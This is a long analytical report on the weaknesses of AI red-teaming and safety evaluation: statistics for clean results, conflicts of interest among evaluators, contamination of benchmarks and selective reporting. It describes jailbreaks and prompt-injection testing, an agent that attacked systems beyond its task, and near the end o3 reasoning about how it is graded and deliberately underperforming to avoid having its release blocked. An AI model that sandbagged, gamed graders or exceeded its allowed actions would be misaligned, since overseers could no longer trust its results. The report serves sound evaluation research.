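The calculation assumes that the flaws one team found are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. Real teams rarely meet this condition. Two teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools will find the same obvious flaws, which increases the overlap. If they shared 20 flaws instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams would have found 50 different flaws and believe that only 10 remained, although the assistant was no safer than before.

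Flaws that neither team could have found do not affect the estimate. Suppose the assistant has 80 more flaws that appear only in languages nobody on either team speaks. All three counts and the estimate of 100 stay the same, but the true number is now 180.

The estimate will instead be far too high if the teams divide up the work, with one testing biology and the other privacy, because they will share almost no findings.

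A developer that wants to use this method should choose an external team that works differently from its own, and let it finish a first round before showing it the internal list. Evaluators reasonably ask for such a list, since AEF-1 counts the system's known weaknesses among the information they may need, but they could receive it for a second round. The developer also has to leave the system unchanged until both teams finish the first round, and someone has to judge whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

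The Hugging Face investigators ran a related check on their data by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. METR concluded from this that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check could not cover messages that never reached the board, and the investigators knew that some agents had also exchanged files elsewhere.

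### No failures in 300 trials

Kaur's calculation, which compared a risky system with an acceptable one, needs a guess at how often the risky one fails. A simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate without any such guess. Suppose testers draw 300 requests at random from those that users actually make, and the assistant answers all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

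(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an assistant passes all 300 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1% of requests. An assistant that failed more often would have passed all 300 less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials.

With a failure rate just under one in a hundred, a service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They also need reliable grading. If the grader recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit after 300 trials with no recorded failures is 2% rather than 1%.

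None of this applies to an attacker, who does not pick requests at random. If one odd phrasing in a million always gets past the assistant's safeguards, the chance that 300 random requests include it is about 0.03%, so the test will almost certainly find nothing. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it for as long as it works and pass it on to others.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds one time in 200. A test of 300 attempts then has a 22% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should do better, because they learn from each refusal. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and 300 variations on one failed trick are closer to a single trial than to 300.

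Counting people is a better test than counting prompts. In the invited round of Anthropic's test of its classifiers, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of possible attackers, the rule of three would put the share who could find one in similar conditions below about 1.6%. In the open round, on a later version of the system, one of 339 participants (about 0.3%) found one. That is well within the limit, but a single success can be enough if the attacker shares the method. Bounty hunters also aren't a random sample of attackers, and a hostile state could put in far more effort than any of them.

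When a red team fails to break a safeguard that faces determined attackers, reporting how much effort the team made is better than reporting a failure rate. Readers can interpret a claim such as "Six biologists attacked this version for three weeks without success", and another team can try to disprove it.

### What testers have to report when they find nothing

Two guides from 2026 set out what evaluators should disclose. OpenAI published one in May for outside evaluators of its own and other models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the other, *Best Practice*, in July. *Best Practice* covers automated tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, but much of its advice on keeping records is still useful to a red team. The table sorts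 both guides' advice under the five things a reader needs to judge a negative result.

| What readers need to know | OpenAI's guidance | International Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test estimates an ability, checks a safeguard or compares models, and exactly which system it covers | The purpose of the test and a precise definition of what it measures, both settled in advance |
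| Elicitation | The tools and software around the model, and how closely the setup matches the claim | Every setting the testers tried, kept or dropped, and why |
| Effort | Turns, retries, time, computing and cost | The number of test items and of trials for each |
| Stopping rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule; preregistration comes closest |
| Validity checks | Cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance | Reading the logs, checking automated graders against people, and reporting uncertainty |

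If a red team tries only simple prompts, its results support conclusions only about simple prompts. OpenAI cites AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, in which expert testers used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to write software that kept a jailbreak in place from one turn to the next. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed prompts by hand might have missed how serious the problem was.

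**Elicitation and effort.** In another AISI test, models' hacking performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI says that evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound, and the same applies to failed attacks. A criminal who can afford 100 million tokens may break into a system using a model that failed with 10 million.

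OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a danger. That is true if no real attacker could spend that much, but it is also a convenient argument for a developer whose model has just failed a test. Evaluators can avoid most of this dispute by reporting results at several budgets, along with the expected cost of one success.

**Stopping rule.** The gap in both guides matters a good deal. Suppose the assistant fails one time in a hundred, so a test of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of coming out clean, with no failures. The developer makes a small change after each bad result and tests again. Even if none of the changes helps, the chance of at least one clean result in ten tests is about 40%. A reader who sees only the clean result will think the assistant is safer than it is. Red teams are also tempted to stop at a convenient moment.

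Preregistration solves part of the problem. Evaluators agree on their experiments and draft the report before they start testing the model, a practice the International Network borrows from other fields of research. A red team can't plan every attack in advance, because it has to follow up on what it finds. It can still set the number of hours or the end date beforehand, and report every round of testing, including those that led to repairs.

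**Validity checks.** A model may fail a dangerous task because the task was broken, because it refused to try, or because it recognised the test and held back. Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, for example, so an agent's failure on them is not evidence about its hacking ability. Testers have to read a sample of the transcripts to find out why a model failed, and Irregular's error shows why they should also check what the model could reach during the test.

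A useful negative report on the chat assistant could be quite short, as in this example. Six biologists attacked the release version for three weeks and stopped on a date they had set beforehand. In 4,000 attempts, they got no answer that the graders considered both correct and helpful to an attacker, although they got several such answers from an unguarded copy on the first day. Another expert then read 200 randomly chosen conversations and found no harmful answer that the graders had missed. By the rule of three, the graders had probably missed a harmful answer in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations.

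Few evaluators have to publish this much. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), says that disclosure norms vary between developers, governments and independent researchers. Feffer and Sinha's charge of "security theater" applies whenever evaluators report finding nothing but don't say how hard they looked, because readers can't distinguish their test from one that was never meant to find failures.

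Defenders of red-teaming can reply that exercises do produce bad results, and that developers sometimes publish them. OpenAI, for example, described AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in its own guidance. The reply is convincing for tests like that one, where the testers had the skill and freedom to embarrass the developer and did so. A clean result from the same testers, with the same access and effort, should also be taken seriously.

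Full reporting may be too much work for small evaluators, and the International Network does not say which steps they should prioritize. Some of the most useful information takes almost no effort to provide, such as the number of attempts, the date the testers planned to stop, and how many earlier rounds had ended badly.

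## Whether payment and control over publication change the findings

A red team can skip the attack most likely to embarrass its client without being told to, and still report how many attempts it made and when it planned to stop. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for a company's contracts can come to favour it without realising. A developer can influence the people who test its chat assistant in at least six ways.

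| What the developer controls | How this could change the report on the assistant |
|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires a team known for gentle reports |
| Payment | The team skips expensive tests because the fee is low, or softens its conclusion to please the client |
| Other business | The team's parent company also earns money by helping customers use the assistant |
| Future jobs | A biologist who hopes to work for the developer gives it the benefit of the doubt |
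| Access | The team tones down a finding so that it can test the next model |
| Publication | The team reports a serious failure and the developer removes it |

Developers' control over publication can mislead readers even if every tester is honest. Suppose ten teams each test a different model and four find a serious problem. If developers block half of the bad reports, readers see six clean reports and two bad ones. They will think that 25% of the models have a serious problem, rather than 40%.

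Payment gets the most attention because of scandals in other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees. A scandal shows that money can corrupt an audit, but it takes an experiment to find out how often this happens and whether a different arrangement would have prevented it.

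### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor measured pollutants on three visits. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

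The rules for auditors were strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

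The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for two years. Duflo and colleagues left a random half under the old system and made four changes for the others:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
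4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when the colleges measured again, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an invented number would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

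The changes cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to change.

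Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. Some false reporting continued under the new rules.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system closely resembles testing commissioned by AI developers. The experiment gives good reason to expect some bias in such testing, and to doubt that certificates and time limits alone will remove it. It does not show how large that bias would be, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

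A red team's result is harder to check than a measurement of smoke from a chimney, which a second team can repeat ten days later and expect a similar number. If a second red team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats the first team's work, would work better for the parts of an evaluation that someone can repeat exactly, such as a benchmark score or a jailbreak that the first team claims to have reproduced.

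Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign and a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model, and in most places a developer faces no comparable penalty for a bad result. Better reports would therefore change developers' behaviour less, unless customers or governments acted on them.

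AI evaluators also differ from the Gujarat auditors, many of whom were selling a cheap document that nobody expected to be accurate. An evaluator such as METR has a reputation to lose and has publicly criticised the companies it works with. Its reports are much more likely to contain softened wording than invented numbers, and softened wording is harder to detect.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

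Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its contribution. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic gave "the importance and urgency of this work" as the reason and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces the idea to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers' models.

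Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its model Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt Claude, and a damaging report from its subsidiary Faculty could reduce Accenture's sales.

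Accenture also has reasons not to favor Anthropic. Its customers will blame it if a model it recommended fails, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a stake in the reputation of both companies.

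The arrangement doesn't meet the standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the day of the announcement. That standard would bar evaluators from having other significant business with AI developers. Anthropic openly acknowledged the problem with payment, but pooled funding would not address the business partnership. None of this shows that Faculty has softened a finding, since its evaluators had not reported anything when the announcement was made.

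### METR takes no money from developers

METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026). In the six months to August 2026, donors promised METR about five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. Koivula and Tlaie had called philanthropy too unpredictable to support independent testing. It has since supported METR very well, but smaller evaluators can't count on similar donations.

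Developers can still influence METR even though it refuses payment. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The clearest evidence of such influence comes from the evaluators themselves. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stood by their findings and said the editing and redaction had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

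Their motive was reasonable, because an investigation that frightens developers away could prevent the next one. But readers can't tell how much this softened the report. An evaluator that refuses money can still have a reason to keep the developer happy, and here two respected evaluators have acknowledged, to their credit, that this affected their judgement. Anthropic's later decision to give METR more access after a critical review suggests that criticism may be less likely to drive developers away than evaluators fear, at least for METR.

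### The talks over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

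Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

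The report relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. Requiring newcomers to get approval before publishing affects the evaluators with the least reputation to protect them. Anthropic describes the requirement as temporary while both sides learn to work together, and the terms it published on 15 October gave METR much more freedom.

Companies also have reason to fear for their trade secrets, because an evaluator who moves between laboratories could carry ideas to a competitor. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make evaluators depend more heavily on a single developer. Another proposal, to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

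### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who can explain its records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according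 to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*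 (2026). METR declined to comment.

The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, which is normal in an employment dispute but leaves outsiders unable to check its account. The researchers know only the reasons OpenAI gave them. The two accounts also overlap, since OpenAI may see mishandling of information in actions that Korbak regards as doing his job.

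Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied in its statement that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. That promise does less to address Balesni and Korbak's other worry, that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders. Employees who believe the wrong conversation could get them fired will say less, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and by giving written reasons when it accuses someone of breaking the rules.

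### What each remedy would fix

Most proposals for protecting independence deal with one or two of the developer's forms of influence and leave the others in place.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the evaluator's ties and limits | Every incentive behind those ties |
| Cooling-off period | The prospect of moving straight to a job with the developer | Selection, payment, other business, access and publication |
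| Pooled fund that chooses and pays evaluators | The developer's choice of evaluator and direct payment | Other business, future jobs, access and publication; the industry's influence over the fund |
| Assignment by a third body | The developer's choice of evaluator | Payment, unless someone else sets and pays the fee; other business, future jobs, access and publication |
| Government payment | Dependence on the developer's money | Selection, unless the government also chooses; other business, future jobs, access and publication; political pressure |

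Disclosure is useful and takes little effort, and SecureBio already states whether a company paid for an assessment. But readers usually can't work out how much a conflict of interest matters just from knowing that it exists.

Koivula and Tlaie describe a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, each contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to switch to assessing another company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would provide initial money to help start the fund. Since the Forum represents the developers, it should have no say afterwards in who gets the work.

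The Gujarat experiment suggests that remedies should be combined. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay without checks leaves room for side payments, and that auditors who are checked but not randomly assigned still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment also needs a fee high enough to cover proper work. Rotation alone looks weak, because Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were inventing their readings.

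Insurers could also pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that they should want accurate reports because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Koivula and Tlaie note that a serious AI failure could affect the whole world at once, which makes it harder to insure than a car crash. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends more research rather than any particular payment model.

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Evaluators would have a reason not to be lenient if the government could withdraw their licences. But if developers still chose among the licensed firms, they could look for the most lenient one, as factories did in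 Gujarat.

None of the five remedies guarantees an evaluator access to the next model. Only a binding commitment or a legal right, like the one the European Commission would have under its draft rules, can do that. For evaluators that already rely on donations, METR and Redwood's admission makes the lack of guaranteed access a more pressing problem than payment.

### Evidence that would settle the question

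Nobody has published a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. Such an experiment could adapt an idea from the economic theorist Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

A trusted body could plant known flaws in copies of a model, for example by training one copy to answer a dangerous request phrased in an unusual way. It would randomly assign evaluators to either a developer that chooses and pays its testers or a central fund, and keep a full log of their work. If the developer-paid teams found fewer of the planted flaws, payment or selection would have affected how hard they looked. If they found as many but left more out of their reports, payment or selection would have affected what they were willing to write. The body could also guarantee half the evaluators access to the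 next model, to test separately the effect of the threat of losing access.

The main obstacle is the small number of evaluations. If false reassurance were as common as in Gujarat and a reform reduced it as sharply, from 29% of reports to about 6%, researchers would need around 40 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's list of model evaluations contains 15 reports since March 2023. Planting several flaws in each model would help, but less than running the same number of separate evaluations, because a team that finds one flaw is more likely to find the others.

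Measuring the effect of publication control would be much easier. Evaluators could give a draft to a third party before the developer sees it, and the third party could later count the findings that the developer's review removed or weakened. It could publish the counts without revealing secrets. Evaluators could start with their next report, since they already write a draft for the developer to review.

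## How test results become a target

Even a report that nobody has softened can mislead readers if the developer trained its model on the test questions. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A teacher who drills a class on last year's exam will raise the pupils' marks on that exam far more than their grasp of the subject.

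Red-team findings are especially prone to becoming targets because developers collect them in order to act on them. When a biologist gets dangerous instructions out of the chat assistant, the developer should fix the problem. But the biologist has reported only a few examples, and training the model to refuse those may leave the rest of the problem unfixed.

Suppose a trick that disguises dangerous requests as lesson plans works in 100 different wordings. The red team reports 20 of them, and the developer trains the assistant to refuse only those 20. A retest on the reported wordings finds no failures, although the other 80 still work. A retest on 20 wordings drawn at random from all 100 would find about 16 failures. The retest on the reported wordings would also have found no failures if the assistant had learned to recognize the trick in any wording.

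### Training on test questions

If test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory. In a test of safeguards, the model then looks safer than it is, because it has learned to refuse those particular requests. In a test of dangerous abilities, it looks more capable than it is.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Each problem describes a fault in a public software project for a model to repair, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI used the results to track models' abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting the results.

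For this audit, GPT-5 questioned one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns on every problem. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that was not explicitly requested in the description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

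Remembering the original repair helped even more because many of the problems were defective. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly hidden tests that rejected correct repairs or checked for things the description didn't mention. Those 82 make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model with no prior knowledge of the problems would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains may come mainly from having seen the answers. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

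OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, sound problems contribute at most about 70 points to the top score, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken problems have tests so lax that incomplete repairs pass. Others require details that the description leaves out, which a model is more likely to supply if it has seen the original code.

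A developer can also raise a score by training on material that merely resembles the test. Singh and colleagues showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained three versions of a small model, changing only how much of the training data came from the Arena. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a general exam unrelated to the Arena.

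| Arena share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the gain is weak evidence about the live ranking. LMArena is right that the live ranking might not rise by as much, but the experiment still shows how far one score can rise without a matching gain elsewhere. The live site is vulnerable too, because prompts recur. In the sample that Singh and colleagues analysed, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the following month.

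Red-teamers also reuse published jailbreaks, which circulate widely, so a model trained on last year's collection will probably do well against a team that starts from that collection.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI said the model's exposure to old flaws may have affected such results, so it also tested Astra on flaws from the previous three months.

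### Repairing only what the red team reported

When Microsoft measured how much safer its Phi-3 models had become, it used prompts its red team had already tried. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem with higher stakes. The company built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks more than it is allowed to. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

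Astra did much better than Sol on a test modelled on a known incident, but much worse on an outside test of similar overreach. In that test, a simulation run by AISI, Astra attacked software suppliers outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. A repair limited to the behaviour OpenAI had already seen would produce this pattern. The comparison doesn't prove that this happened, though, because the two tests differ in other ways and Astra is also the more capable hacker.

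Readers could judge the 0% result better if they knew whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar situations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did not originally make this clear enough. Six days after publishing it, the company added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

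The same automated attacker can be used both to train a model and to test it. OpenAI trains its models against one called GPT-Red to make them resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent. It also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests of the same weakness. In those tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower, but against a kind of attacker it had been trained to resist. OpenAI also brought in the security firm Gray Swan for a separate test, and half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training.

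Those fixed tests have a different bias, which would make a new model look safer even if OpenAI had fixed nothing. Their prompts come from attackers that OpenAI instructed to break its earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on one prompt in ten, but on unrelated prompts. A test made up only of the old model's failures would give the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one 10%, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to score lower for this reason. The new model's score can still be useful on its own, but the gap between the two models' scores is a poor measure of progress.

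### Picking the best of 20 versions

Training often leaves a developer with several versions of a model that are about equally good. Suppose there are 20 such versions of the chat assistant, and each truly fails on 10% of hostile requests. The developer tests all of them on the same 200 items. Because the test is a limited sample, some versions will do better than others by luck. The standard error of each result is

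√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

With 20 independent results, statisticians expect the lowest to fall about 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The best version's expected failure rate on the test is therefore

10% − 1.87 × 2.1% ≈ 6%

The developer can truthfully report 12 failures in 200 attempts, but users will get an assistant that fails as often as the other 19 versions. The effect is even larger when there is a pass mark. If the developer may release only a version that fails on at most 7% of the items, each version has about a 9% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 86%.

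These figures assume that each version's luck is independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so their results are more alike and choosing the best one benefits less from luck. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, the best version would score about 7.2%. A longer test also reduces the effect of luck. With 2,000 items and independent results, the developer could expect to report about 8.7%. If some versions really are safer than others, choosing the best score partly selects for that difference, so only part of the apparent improvement is due to chance.

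Chatbot Arena allowed this kind of selection. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. In votes they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could see each private version's score without having to publish it.

The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names to see how much luck affected the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them in the ranking. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

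LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a developer can still benefit from that error by publishing only the higher score. LMArena's better argument is that, by its own analysis, a developer that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points from luck after 3,000 votes, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in. On the Elo scale these rankings use, 11 points means winning about 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. So the selection effect is probably real but small, at least on the Arena.

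LMArena's September 2025 policy still lets developers test several versions privately, but the site marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. Red-team results rarely get this kind of correction. A safety test of 200 items usually ends once the developer has chosen its version, and no new testers follow whose results would reduce the effect of luck on the score.

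LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best version is good for everyone, which is true if the public gets that version. In April 2025, LMArena said in a statement that Willison reproduced that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to please human voters. Meta had released a different model for download, so the score did not apply to it.

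### Choosing the tester, the date and the settings

A developer can select among tests in the same way. If it can choose from five testing firms, three dates and four sets of instructions, it has 60 possible tests of a single version. It doesn't need to run them all, because it will have some idea from experience which firm is lenient and which dates and instructions suit its model.

There is little public evidence that AI developers do this. The clearest example of a client choosing a lenient tester still comes from the factories in Gujarat. LMArena's policy does allow some of these choices. The developer of a public model may choose its system prompt, and the developer of an unreleased model may withdraw it before its rating has settled. The existence of these rules is not evidence that anyone has abused them.

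Infrastructure can also influence coding scores, so the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) documented its hardware for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and checked its setup by reproducing the figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The computing budget affects results too, as AISI's hacking tests showed. A developer could therefore set a small budget to make its model look harmless, or a large one to make it look powerful, and give a respectable technical reason for either choice.

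### Models that recognise a test

All of these distortions begin with a choice people made about the data, the repair or the test. A model can also distort a result by recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently. This can happen even if the testers kept every question secret, because the model may be able to tell that the scenario is artificial.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how o3 became more likely to recognize alignment tests during training. It compared checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The researchers ran the checkpoints through alignment tests from an earlier study with Apollo Research and measured how often the model reasoned that it was in such a test. The share of samples with this reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training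 included no alignment scenarios. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

OpenAI also measured a broader behavior it calls "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it. Metagaming increased on tests of ability as well. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also grew in scenarios where reasoning length hardly changed. OpenAI suspects that metagaming helps the model earn rewards. If so, more training of this kind will tend to produce more of it.

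A model that recognises a test may still misbehave. In one scenario, o3 had to report its answers to a safety board that could deny it an upgrade. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In another scenario, it learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its release. It misbehaved, mostly by deliberately scoring low, in 1.7% of samples at the end of capability training and in 10.8% as a finished product. A red team testing for dangerous capabilities could underestimate such a model.

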